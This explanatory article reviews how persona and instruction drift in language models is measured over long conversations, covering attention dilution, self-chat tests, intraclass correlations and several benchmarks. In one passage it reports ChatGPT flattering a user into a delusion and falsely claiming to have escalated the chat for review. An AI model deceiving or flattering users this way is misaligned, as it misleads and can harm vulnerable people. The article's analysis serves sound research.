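# Measuring whether AI personas and instructions hold over long conversations

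## What persona drift is and how a measurement of it is judged

Persona drift is a systematic change, over the course of a conversation, in how closely a language model's behaviour matches the character or manner its developer wants it to keep. For example, a hotel chatbot set up as a courteous, slightly formal concierge still sounds like one after two questions, but after sixty it may sound like any other chatbot. If the model instead stops following a rule, such as "answer in three bullet points", the change is called instruction drift. Companies that deploy these models mostly assume that both persona and rules will hold until the end of the conversation. This is harder to check than it seems, because a score measuring either one can fall late in a conversation for reasons unrelated to the conversation's length.

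### What the model has in front of it

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, based on the text before it. A company that builds a product on the model steers it with a system prompt, a text that precedes the conversation and sets who the model should be and which rules it should follow. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, gives the example of an airline whose system prompt forbids its customer-service chatbot to discuss the weather, a rule the passenger may never see. Anthropic wants Claude to do what a new employee would do, which is to follow the rule and guess the reason for it, that nobody should take a chatbot's remark as a forecast of delays.

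A system prompt can also assign a persona, which can be a character, a set of traits, a role or a manner of speaking. Training can produce one too. ChatGPT, for example, has a recognisable manner even without a system prompt from an outside developer.

All of this has to fit into the context window, the text that a model can draw on for its next reply. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* explains that for each reply the model receives the system prompt, every earlier message from both sides and the new message, so the window fills as the conversation continues. Anthropic's current models take up to a million tokens, several novels' worth, though the company warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills. Once a conversation outgrows the window, some applications drop or summarise the oldest messages, which can remove an early instruction. But drift also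 occurs in far shorter conversations, while the full system prompt is still in the window.

A model can stop following instructions that it receives afresh every time, partly because the conversation dilutes them as it grows. To produce a token, the model uses attention, which takes a weighted average of information from the tokens before it, with weights that add up to one. If the weights were all equal, a system prompt of 200 tokens would hold half the total weight after 200 tokens of conversation, a tenth after 1,800 and a hundredth after 19,800.

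Real models do not weight tokens equally, so Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, directly measured how a prompt's effect fades. Xiang gave small open models pairs of different prompts, added the same human-written passage after both, and tracked how much the model's internal states still differed as the passage went on. The difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the number of tokens since the prompt. Beyond the first layers of the trained models, α was between about 0.55 and 0.7, so each tenfold increase in t left between a fifth and a little over a quarter of the difference. When Xiang artificially raised the attention on an instruction, the models followed it better but also began to echo it in their replies.

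These passages were at most about 2,000 tokens long, and their text was the same whatever the prompt. In a real chat, the model's own replies help sustain the persona because they stay in its context window. After forty courteous replies, a model playing a concierge has forty examples of courtesy in that window, along with any lapses.

In many failures the model can still restate the rule it breaks, so "forgetting" is the wrong word for them. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested seven models on conversations in which the user sets a standing rule, chats about related things and then makes a request to which the rule applies. At the test point it split the conversation into two copies, asking the model to restate the rule in one and continuing with the request in the other. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could restate the rule that it broke in the other copy.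 *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) found much the same with research proposals: models restated the original brief almost perfectly on request while their proposals departed from it. These results don't refute dilution, because a question about the rule directs the model's attention to it in a way that an ordinary request does not.

Long conversations also go wrong outside the laboratory. In May 2025 ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner, that he had discovered a mathematical formula of limitless potential and that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler (2025), a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed over a million words of transcript in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. He found that after Brooks had seen through the delusion, ChatGPT repeatedly told him that it had escalated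 the chat to OpenAI for review, which it had no means of doing. According to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*, the episode took 300 hours over about three weeks, and OpenAI responded that it involved an earlier version of ChatGPT. No operator had assigned a persona, so the failure was in ChatGPT's trained behaviour. The transcript alone cannot show how much of the failure came with length, since ChatGPT's responses were generally flattering to users that spring.

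OpenAI later reported a 50% improvement in safe responses in long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). It did not give the starting rate or the variation between runs, and the work did not cover delusions.

### Four things that "unstable" can mean

An appendix to *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026) gives an example of what looks like drift. The user told a model to begin every reply with the letter r. The model did so in its first reply, but not in its fourth or tenth. One conversation isn't enough to tell whether this is drift, because at least four different things can make a model look unstable.

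One possible explanation is chance. Models normally choose each token by weighted random sampling, and a setting called "temperature" controls how much the choices vary, so the same conversation can go differently on two runs. A model that obeyed the letter-r rule in half its replies throughout the conversation would still produce this pattern of one pass followed by two failures one time in eight. Zhu and Yuan checked for chance by rerunning three of their models at temperature 0.7, with three samples per item, and the results moved by at most 2.1 points. This suggests that their averages are stable, though individual answers can still change between runs without moving the average.

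Wording can do more damage. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg on moral dilemmas. They changed the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and many of the models' preferences reversed. Elsewhere, Lin notes, trivial changes of format have moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. This matters for drift because researchers usually test a persona with probes, which are fixed questions or tasks that they put to the model at chosen points of a conversation. If the probe at round 40 differs from the probe at round 1 by so much as its punctuation, the punctuation may explain the difference in scores. (A round is one user message and the model's reply; a turn is a single message.)

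Companies also update the models behind their products, sometimes without notice. A laboratory that ran its short conversations before an update that changed the model's behaviour, and its long ones afterwards, would report that change as drift. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) lists silent updates among the things that make a study impossible to replicate. ChatGPT's flattery, for example, changed while people were using the product, and Adler complained at the time, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, that OpenAI had not run the tests that would have caught it.

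A change counts as drift only if it comes with the length of the conversation, and the evidence for such change is uneven. In the 240 conversations of *StateWise* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, followed 88.7% of the rules in force at its first turn and 65.3% at its eighth. The users also revised their rules during the conversations, which may account for part of the fall. Zhu and Yuan tested seven models, most of them much larger, and found little change on average. The share of answers that satisfied both the request and the standing rule was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, by their own count of turns. Gemini-3.1-Pro fell ten points, but Zhu and Yuan scored only 125 answers per model, spread over five depths, so ten points amount to two or three answers.

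Longer conversations can also contain more pressure from the user, which may affect the model more than length does. Kruthof had users push models to improve a research proposal over six rounds ("Make it more novel") and compared the results with six rounds in which the user only wrote "Continue." On a scale from 0 to 4 for keeping to the brief, the pressured proposals scored about a third of a point lower. Such comparisons need a control prefix, which is a conversation history of similar length but different content. Without one, researchers cannot tell whether a model drifted because the conversation was long or because the user was pushy.

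### From behaviour to a score

Because there are thousands of replies to check, an LLM judge usually decides whether a model still sounds like its persona, such as a concierge. An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's answers against a rubric. Zhu and Yuan used GPT-5.4 at temperature 0. It received the whole conversation, the rule and the reply, and returned a pass or a fail with one sentence of justification. On persona items, it agreed with the consensus of human raters at a kappa of 0.91 (kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would give, and 1 is perfect). GPT-5.4 was also one of the seven models tested, which seems to conflict with Zhu and Yuan's statement that no model judged itself.

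Judges differ in severity, so switching judges between the early and late rounds could make a model appear to drift when it hasn't. Kruthof had two judges score the same runs, and GPT-5.4 scored them 0.535 points lower than Claude Opus 4.6 did on a scale from 0 to 4. The gap was about the same with and without pressure from the user, so both judges found the decline under pressure. But they disagreed widely on how often a model's final proposal stretched or broke a constraint that the model could restate correctly. For GPT-5.4's proposals under pressure, the rate was 7.9% with Opus as judge and 42.1% with GPT-5.4 itself as judge. Human raters were stricter than the automated judge, flagging 61 of the 486 items both scored, while the judge flagged 26.

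Psychologists have long had to live with fallible scores, and their basic model of one is short:

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average result that endless repetitions of the same test would give, and the error is the difference between a particular result and that average. The repetitions are imaginary for people, who remember the first test, but researchers can actually repeat a test on a model by rerunning it from exactly the same point.

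Take twenty hotel chatbots with the same concierge persona, and score each from 0 to 100 for how well it kept the part in one conversation. (The numbers here are invented.) Say that the observed scores have a variance of 100 and the true scores a variance of 40. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the two variances simply add, and the other 60 is error. Reliability is the share of the variance that reflects real differences between the chatbots:

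reliability = true variance / observed variance = 40 / 100 = 0.40

If one chatbot is scored at round 1 and again at round 30, both scores contain error, so the difference between them has an error variance of 120, or a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, a chatbot that has not changed will show a drop of ten points or more about 18% of the time. Out of twenty unchanged chatbots, three or four would seem to have drifted. The average change across all twenty has a standard error of only about 2.4 points, so the same poor measure could still detect a ten-point fall that they all shared.

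Reliability also puts a ceiling on validity, which is how far a score measures what its users say it measures. One way to check validity is to correlate the score with an outside criterion, such as how often each chatbot stays in character over a year of real conversations. Suppose that somebody could count this perfectly. The error in the test has nothing to do with the count, so it widens the spread of the scores and adds nothing to their agreement with the criterion:

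observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Because the true correlation cannot exceed 1, a reliability of 0.40 limits the observed correlation to √0.40, or about 0.63, though chance can push it higher in a small sample. A true correlation of 0.5 would show up as roughly 0.32, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the test has little to do with the behaviour.

High reliability does not guarantee that a questionnaire measures the intended trait. Lin's review mentions models that agree with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". A questionnaire that picked up only this readiness to agree could return the same scores on every run without measuring extroversion.

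Psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, has three tools for judging a measurement of persona drift. Test-retest reliability is the degree to which a test gives the same score when repeated under the same conditions, usually measured by the intraclass correlation (ICC). Measurement invariance means that a given score stands for the same level of the trait at round 100 as at round 1, or in one model as in another. Generalizability theory is used to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each part of the test, such as the probe, the conversation and the judge, and how many of each are needed for a dependable score.

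Lin's workflow paper says researchers may need to establish invariance before comparing scores across models, versions or systematically varied prompts. A hundred rounds of chat change the prompt greatly. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, object that many benchmarks still consist of isolated trials and call for repeated testing over long interactions. No published study appears to have applied all three tools to long conversations.

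## The 2024 self-chat test of system prompts

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, made an early measurement of drift by having a chatbot talk to a copy of itself. The chatbots they tested are long obsolete, but other researchers still cite the result and the paper's explanation that a model's attention to its system prompt declines as the conversation continues. Li and colleagues used "persona" for anything specified in a system prompt, including plain rules, so their score covers both persona drift and instruction drift.

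### How the test works

One copy of the model plays the user and the other is the chatbot under test, each with its own system prompt. In Li and colleagues' example, the simulated user's prompt is "You are very happy! Always respond with lots of joy." and the chatbot's is "Always reply in French." The simulated user opens with a stock question ("What's your take on celebrity culture?"), and the two copies talk for eight rounds.

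After the conversation was finished, Li and colleagues went back to each round and replaced the simulated user's message with the probe "What do you do in London as a tourist?" At round 1 the chatbot's context window held only the system prompt and the probe, while at round 8 it also held the seven earlier rounds of chat. The probes never became part of the conversation, so answering one could not affect the answer to the next.

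A short program then scored each answer from 0 to 1. For the French rule, it ran the answer through a language-detection library and returned the probability that the text was French. An answer that began "Je visiterais la Tour de Londres" would score close to 1, and the same answer in English close to 0.

Li and colleagues wrote 100 system prompts, each with its own probe and scoring program, in five categories: answer format, character, facts to remember, language, and multiple-choice questions. In one prompt, the model is a cat and may reply only in meows and purrs. In another, it must keep a secret number. The main experiment used 200 random pairs of these prompts on LLaMA2-chat-70B, which Meta released in 2023.

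Within eight rounds the average score had fallen substantially. In another 200 pairs, the score of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the same period, fell less, by 10%. This drop is probably not due to chance. Scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so an average over 200 independent conversations has a standard error of at most 0.5/√200, or about 0.035, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of at most 0.05. If the 10% means 0.10 on the scale, the drop is at least two standard errors.

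The chatbot also seemed to take on its partner's persona. When Li and colleagues inserted the simulated user's probe instead, and scored the answer with the simulated user's program, scores rose over the conversation. In the example, the chatbot would use less French and sound more joyful. But some of the rise may come from the chatbot's own prompt losing its effect. A model that answers everything in meows will fail almost any other persona's probe, and once it stops meowing, its score on that probe goes up, whatever persona its partner has. Li and colleagues could have checked this by also scoring the chatbot against a third persona that neither copy had.

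### One probe for each prompt

Scoring with a program avoids much of the trouble with LLM judges, because a program always gives identical answers the same score. The probe's wording also stays the same.

But each prompt has only one probe, and more than half of the prompts share the same question about London. Some of the other probes are doubtful tests of the persona. One prompt makes the model a financial trader, and its probe asks for the model's favourite school subject, with economics among the options. A trader could plausibly prefer physics. Another prompt forbids the word "and", a rule that any one-word answer satisfies. If replies got shorter as the chat went on, that score would improve without the model following the rule any better.

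The averages also don't show how individual conversations changed. An answer is usually either in French or not, so an average of 0.7 on the French rule would mean that about 70% of the chatbots answered in French. The rest may have switched abruptly, and a few English replies in the context window make further English more likely. A smooth decline in the average could therefore come from many sudden lapses at different rounds.

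### Does attention decay cause drift?

To test their explanation, Li and colleagues added up the attention weights on the system prompt each time the chatbot wrote a token, and called the prompt's share of the total π. In 12 conversations with LLaMA2-7B, a smaller model, π stayed roughly level within each of the chatbot's replies and dropped sharply from one reply to the next. The chat version, which Meta had trained further on human feedback, had a higher π, but π still decayed.

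Li and colleagues proposed a geometric reason for these steps. In a simplified model, each token is a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the system prompt's tokens all lie within a narrow cone. Under the model's assumptions, the chatbot's own tokens stay close to that cone, while the user's tokens can point anywhere, which widens it. They proved that if the user's tokens were random, the cone would almost certainly fill the whole space after a little over 4D of them, where D is the number of dimensions. For LLaMA2-chat-70B, D is 8,192, so this would take about 33,000 tokens. The chatbot's context window holds only 4,096, so the cone can widen within it but can't fill the space.

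The measurements are also limited, because they come from only one of 1,024 attention heads (units that each compute their own set of weights) in a model a tenth the size of the one that drifted. Li and colleagues wrote that they had shown "merely the co-occurrence" of decay and drift. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) explains that a token's influence depends on both its attention weight and the content it passes on. Xiang found that in a trained model much of the weight goes to tokens that carry no information specific to the prompt.

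Xiang also tested the dilution hypothesis directly, though on a tiny model, Pythia-160m. Raising the attention on the prompt to offset the dilution made the prompt's trace in the model's last layer fade much more slowly. With ten times as much text after the prompt, about 56% of the difference between two prompts remained, compared with 22% without the boost. An equally strong boost to other text, used as a control, left about 30%. So dilution seems to cause the fading, at least in this model.

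It is less clear that the fading causes the drift in behaviour. When Xiang tested how well models followed instructions in multi-turn conversations, a boost that grew with the conversation helped no more than a constant boost of the same average strength. If decay were the main cause of drift, the growing boost should have done better. In a preliminary run, the model's own text also diluted the prompt about as fast as human text did, whereas in the cone model the chatbot's own replies do almost no harm. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes attention decay as only a contributing mechanism and adds that sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what its user wants to hear, may make drift worse.

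### Forcing the model to attend

Li and colleagues' remedy, split-softmax, raises the system prompt's share of attention at every step and shrinks the weights on everything else, so that the total is still one:

share of the system prompt: π becomes π^k

share of everything else: 1 − π becomes 1 − π^k

The setting k lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller k gives a stronger boost. With k = 0.5, a share of 25% doubles to 50%, while a share of 4% grows fivefold to 20%. The method therefore helps most where the prompt's share has shrunk. It needs no retraining.

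To save computing time, Li and colleagues tested split-softmax on only 20 pairs, built from five of their 100 prompts. They compared it with repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, and with classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference. To measure how much each method hurt the model's performance, they asked it questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, partway through the conversation. With all three methods, the more closely the model kept to its prompt, the more its exam score fell. For the same drop in exam score, split-softmax generally kept the model at least as close to its prompt as the other two methods did.

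However, its advantage was in the early rounds. In later rounds, where drift is the problem, repeating the prompt worked better. Repetition uses up space in the context window, but that matters less now than it did when windows held 4,096 tokens. Boosting attention too much can also make a model focus on the instruction instead of answering the user's question, as *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) reports for SpotLight, a later method of this kind.

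Eight rounds are too few to tell whether the decline would have continued. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off in rewriting tasks and simulated customer service, and that reminding the model of its goal lowered that level.

### Length or company

By round 8, Li and colleagues' chatbot had both a longer conversation behind it and a lot of text from the simulated user, so the scores can't show how much each contributed to the drift. The drift remained when they repeated the test with an empty system prompt for the simulated user, so the simulated user's assigned persona can't be the only cause. But the simulated user was still a copy of LLaMA 2, and that model's habits may have contributed.

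A control prefix of unrelated text would help separate the effect of length from the effect of what was said. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score falls from 0.9 to 0.6 after seven rounds with the partner, but only to 0.8 after unrelated text of the same length. Then 0.1 of the fall is associated with length and the other 0.2 with what the partner and the chatbot said. The 2024 test would measure only the total fall of 0.3.

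The same problem affects a well-known claim that larger models drift more. In *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) tested nine models by having two copies of each discuss 36 personal questions from a psychological study of how people become close. In the main test the models had no assigned persona. After the 12th, 24th and 36th questions, each model filled in psychological questionnaires with 40 subscales in all. The table gives how many of the 40 subscales showed no statistically significant change.

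| Model family | Smallest model | Next size | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 23 (8B) | 6 (70B) | 7 (405B) |
| Mixtral | 27 (8x7B) | 19 (8x22B) | none tested |
| Qwen 2 | 20 (7B) | 16 (72B) | none tested |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, whose sizes OpenAI has not disclosed, scored 7 and 5.

The pattern is suggestive, but a lack of significant change doesn't mean the scores were stable. Suppose the scores of 40 speakers rise by an average of 0.3 points. If their individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average is 3.8 standard errors from zero and the change is significant. If the standard deviation is 1.5, the same average is only 1.3 standard errors from zero and counts as no change. A small model with erratic answers could therefore look more stable than a large one with consistent answers.

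The small models also often declined the personal questions on the grounds that they were AIs, while the larger ones invented regrets and family histories. Choi and colleagues think these inventions drove the drift, because each one stayed in the conversation and shaped later answers. That seems plausible, but inventing a childhood because none was provided is not a failure to keep a persona.

Choi and colleagues assigned personas to two of the models. Depending on the type of persona, the count rose from 7 to 10 or 16 for the largest Llama and went from 5 to 2 or 6 for GPT-4o. They ran only 10 conversations for each type instead of 20, which makes a change harder to detect.

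Model size did not predict role loss in *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025). The study ran over 2,500 conversations between agents with opposed interests, such as a customer and a hotel, and counted how often an agent dropped its role and began to talk like its partner. The rate ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and the setting. Llama 3.1 had rates of 11.5% at 8B and 9.1% at 70B, lower than many larger commercial models. The lapses typically came after seven or more turns. A check of task completion would have missed most of them, because 93% of all the conversations still ended in a deal.

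### Where two models end up

Conversations between models also follow patterns of their own. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 topics for 20 turns. They turned each reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that places similar texts close together. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies moved towards a region characteristic of that model. This also happened when the models weren't assigned sides, and selected debates ended in much the same regions when rerun. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractors, after the states into which a physical system settles. The term is too strong for some models, since in five of the eight, conversations on different topics ended further apart than they began.

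The most extreme case cited comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 in 2025. In over 90% of conversations between two copies of the model, they moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanging symbols.

When two different models debated, they usually moved towards each other, but not equally. On a scale where 0 is the point a model reaches with a copy of itself and 1 is the point its partner reaches with a copy of itself, Claude Haiku moved 0.27 on average and GPT-4.1 nano moved 0.67. Models paired with Claude Haiku picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself.

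Ko and Geiping did not test LLaMA 2, but if it has a region of this kind, two copies talking to each other would both move toward it. A chatbot told to reply in French could then switch to English because both copies were drifting into LLaMA 2's usual English small talk, and it might keep replying in French far longer with a human customer. Researchers have since tried human-written queries and current models. A simulated user can also hide drift. If its habits happen to match the assigned persona, the chatbot may stay in character by copying the simulated user after the system prompt has stopped having much effect.

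## Asking the same question twice: PICon and test-retest reliability

One way to tell drift from chance is to ask a model the same question again in a new conversation. *PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) does this with persona agents, which are language models that stand in for particular people in surveys, medical training and product design. Its test, PICon, checks only the facts an agent gives about itself, such as its age or job, so it would not detect a change in manner, such as a concierge that became rude but still gave the same birthday.

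### Fifty questions and ten repeats

The method comes from a declassified 1954 CIA report on how the Hungarian secret police exposed false identities. Interrogators asked connected questions about a suspect's life, confronted the suspect with outside facts, and repeatedly asked for the same story.

PICon begins with ten fixed questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, including questions about the agent's year of birth and number of children. GPT-5 then asks forty follow-ups, each based on earlier answers. For example, an agent that claims to be a professor may have to give the code of a course it taught last semester. A second model picks out claims that a web search can check, and the agent confirms whether the search found the right course or employer. At the end, PICon asks the first ten questions again in the same conversation.

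A third model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the transcript and gives three scores from 0 to 1:

internal consistency = harmonic mean of (share of questions the agent really answers) and (share of answers that contradict nothing earlier)

external consistency = harmonic mean of (share of rounds with a checkable claim) and (average share of confirmed claims that the web evidence does not refute)

retest consistency = matching answers / repeated questions

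The harmonic mean of a and b is 2ab/(a + b), which stays close to the lower of the two. An agent that answers a fifth of the questions and never contradicts itself gets 0.33 for internal consistency, while an ordinary average would be 0.60.

For comparison, 63 people took the same 40-to-60-minute interview. They averaged 0.90 for internal consistency, 0.66 for external consistency and 0.94 on the retest. The external score is low because a web search can't confirm most of what people remember about their own lives. On the retest, people lost some points for replies like "I already answered that", which the judge counted as inconsistent. None of the eight groups of agents, of ten personas each, matched the people on the three scores combined.

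### With and without the conversation

Repeating a question in the same session should be an easy test, because the agent's first answer is still in its context window. Kim and colleagues therefore also asked the ten questions again in a new session, where the agent could rely only on its persona. The table gives the average share of matching answers.

| Persona agents | Same session, after the follow-ups | New session | New session, temperature 0, shuffled questions |
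|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPersona | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Nemotron | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Descriptive Persona | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Twin 2K 500 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Character.ai | 0.46 | 0.55 | no data |
| Consistent LLM | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

If the conversation itself makes agents less consistent, their repeated answers should match less often in the same session than in a new one. OpenCharacter, a model fine-tuned for role-play, fits this pattern. Its score was 0.45 lower after the follow-up questions, a difference of about six standard errors. The inconsistency of Character.ai, a commercial service, seems random. Only 55% of its answers matched in a new session, and the further drop to 46% in the same session is within one standard error.

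The conversation made answers more consistent in three groups. Descriptive Persona's consistency, for example, rose from 0.82 to 0.98, probably because the agents copied their earlier answers, including any details they had invented.

This copying can hide drift in the same-session score. A new session removes the first ten answers along with the forty follow-ups, so comparing the two scores doesn't isolate the effect of the follow-ups. A stricter test would keep the follow-ups and delete the first ten answers before repeating the questions. Kim and colleagues also varied the length of the interview and found that, in most cases, retest scores fell slightly as it grew.

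### A model trained to be consistent

The worst result in a new session, 0.31, belongs to a model trained specifically for consistency. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) wanted models that could stay in role as a therapy patient, a student or a chat partner. They defined three measures, all scored by an LLM judge. Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of a model's lines that agree with its persona prompt. Line-to-line consistency is the share that agree with every earlier line. The third checks whether answers to questions about the persona, inferred from the conversation so far, match the prompt.

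They then used such scores as rewards in training and reported that prompt-to-line inconsistency fell by over 55%.

In PICon, 96% of this model's answers contradicted nothing earlier, but it gave a real answer to only 20% of the questions, and many of its replies were irrelevant. An irrelevant reply rarely contradicts anything, so a reward for avoiding contradictions does little to discourage it. Prompt-to-line consistency can also miss contradictions between lines, because it compares each line only with the prompt. If the prompt doesn't mention a birth year, 1999 and 1944 both count as consistent. One agent in the three groups with the lowest retest scores switched between those two years.

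The 0.31 doesn't show that the training made the model worse. PICon did not test the same model before training, and five of the other groups ran on Gemini 3 Flash, which is probably far more capable. An interview about demographics is also unlike the conversations used in the model's training. But the result is a good reason to check any gain in consistency with a measure that wasn't used in training.

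### What an intraclass correlation counts

PICon's retest score is easy to understand, but it makes no allowance for chance. Two coin flips match half the time. A group of agents that all claimed to be employed and childless would also score well on those questions, even if they ignored their personas. For numerical scores, psychologists prefer the intraclass correlation, which compares the differences between personas with the differences between repeated scores for the same persona. It has two main forms:

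consistency ICC = P / (P + E)

absolute-agreement ICC = P / (P + S + E)

P is the variance between personas, S is the variance from any shift that all personas share between the two tests, and E is the remaining error.

In an invented example, four personas score 10, 20, 30 and 40 for warmth early in a conversation, and 5, 15, 25 and 35 late in it. (The numbers in the other worked examples here are also invented.) Every persona drops by exactly 5 points, so there is no other error and E is 0. The variance between the personas is 166.7. The average falls from 25 to 20, and the variance of those two averages is 12.5.

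consistency ICC = 166.7 / 166.7 = 1

absolute-agreement ICC = 166.7 / (166.7 + 12.5) ≈ 0.93

The drift does not affect the consistency form. It lowers the absolute-agreement form, but only to 0.93, which still counts as "excellent" on the usual scale (above 0.90).

The 0.93 also depends on how much the personas differed at the start. If they had scored 22, 24, 26 and 28 early and 17, 19, 21 and 23 late, each would still have dropped 5 points, but P would be 6.7 and the absolute-agreement ICC about 0.35. A developer could therefore get a higher coefficient by testing personas that differ more from one another, even if they drift just as much.

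Like the consistency form, an ordinary correlation ignores a constant shift between the two sets of scores, so it would also be 1 in this example. It is still common in medical research. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, a review of questionnaires for cancer patients in palliative care, found that 18 of 29 studies with continuous scores had used a correlation and no ICC. None of the studies that used an ICC stated which version.

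The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) has ten versions, according to *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks*. Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, noted that researchers had not agreed on which one suits retest studies. The choice depends on which differences count as error. *Stable tendencies in spontaneous working memory usage during flexible behaviour*, a study of human memory, mainly used the consistency form, which ignores a shift shared by all participants, because people may improve with practice and the researchers did not want that to lower the score. In a study of drift, the shared shift is what researchers want to measure. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating the different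 forms side by side, since a consistency ICC above the absolute-agreement one reveals a systematic shift. Researchers should also report the early and late averages, which show the shift's size and direction.

### How big a change has to be

To decide whether one persona has changed, a researcher needs to know the error in its score in points. This is the standard error of measurement, or the typical distance between an observed score and the true one. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.80:

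standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability) = 10 × √0.20 ≈ 4.5

Because a change combines the errors of two scores, its standard error is √2 times as large, or about 6.3. If the errors are normally distributed, a persona that hasn't changed will stay within 1.96 of these standard errors 95% of the time:

smallest reliable change = 1.96 × √2 × 4.5 ≈ 12.4

So a persona that falls from 70 to 60 may not have changed, even though a reliability of 0.80 seems good. Running the test four times at each point and averaging the scores halves the error, which lowers the threshold to 6.2.

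The reliability in this calculation should come from reruns at the same point of the conversation. If it comes from the early and late scores, the absolute-agreement form counts drift as measurement error. For the first four personas above, that gives a standard error of measurement of 3.5 and a threshold of 9.8, so the 5-point drop in every persona's score would be treated as noise.

### PTCBench and Elder-Sim

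The ICCs reported in published studies of model personality need careful reading. *PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models a 60-item personality questionnaire, then repeated it after telling them they were in one of twelve situations, such as at a bar or going through a divorce. It reported ICC(3,1), the reliability of one run, and ICC(3,k), the reliability of an average over k runs.

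| System | One run, neutral | One run, with a situation | Average, neutral | Average, with a situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| CAMEL | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| AutoGen | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

GPT-4o-mini's reliability is mediocre for one run and excellent for an average, and there is no contradiction in that. If r is the reliability of one run, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average as:

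k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.67 and five runs, this comes to 0.91, the published figure. (The main text describes five runs in the neutral condition, but an appendix describes three, which would give 0.86.) But a user talks to one run of a model, not to an average of five. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026), which used both coefficients to test how reliably models classify speakers' moods, likewise treats the average form as an upper limit and the single-run form as the realistic figure.

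In the benchmark's own results, GPT-4o-mini's neuroticism score rose by 11.6 points when it was "going through" a divorce. With a reliability of 0.67 and an assumed standard deviation of 10, the smallest reliable change would be 15.9 points for single runs and 7.1 for averages of five. The rise would therefore count as reliable if the scores were averages of five runs, but not if they came from single runs.

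Some of these coefficients may also be too high. Yu and colleagues accepted a score only if its ICC(3,k) was above 0.8 and reran the others, which removed the most erratic results before the reliability calculation. The second questionnaire came with the model's previous trait scores and some of its earlier answers, so the two tests were not independent.

A smaller problem is that Yu and colleagues describe ICC(3,1) as a measure of absolute agreement, but by the usual convention it is the consistency form, which ignores a shift that affects every score equally. This should hardly matter for reruns of the same test, because there is no reason for every score to be lower on the second run than on the first. It would matter a great deal in a comparison of round 1 with round 100, because every score could fall over a long conversation.

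Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the absolute-agreement form of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) in *Elder-Sim*. They simulated three older adults and three health workers, put each through ten scenarios such as bereavement or trouble with technology, and ran every scenario five times at temperature 0.7. They used a rubric to turn the replies into personality scores. The ICC was 0.856 for agents with only a persona prompt, and 0.958 for agents that also had a memory and a structured account of their beliefs and were fine-tuned on data from a survey of older people in China.

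Wang and colleagues compared repeats of short scenarios, so their ICC measures how repeatable the agents are. They present the result as a reduction in personality drift, but they did not compare early and late points in one conversation. The agents should also be fairly easy to tell apart, since the typical older adult in the simulation is introverted and anxious and the typical health worker is conscientious and agreeable. That raises the ICC, as with the widely spaced personas above.

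The ICCs in *Elder-Sim* can also be checked against its published F values. For k runs, a single-run ICC that ignores or rules out a shared shift is (F − 1)/(F + k − 1), where F is the ratio of the variance between agents to the variance within them. All four ICCs fit this formula with k = 2, although there were five runs. With k = 5, the same F values would give 0.70 for the agents with only a prompt and 0.90 for the best version. The published ICCs therefore either compare only two sets of scores or are too high.

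### Why temperature 0 doesn't settle it

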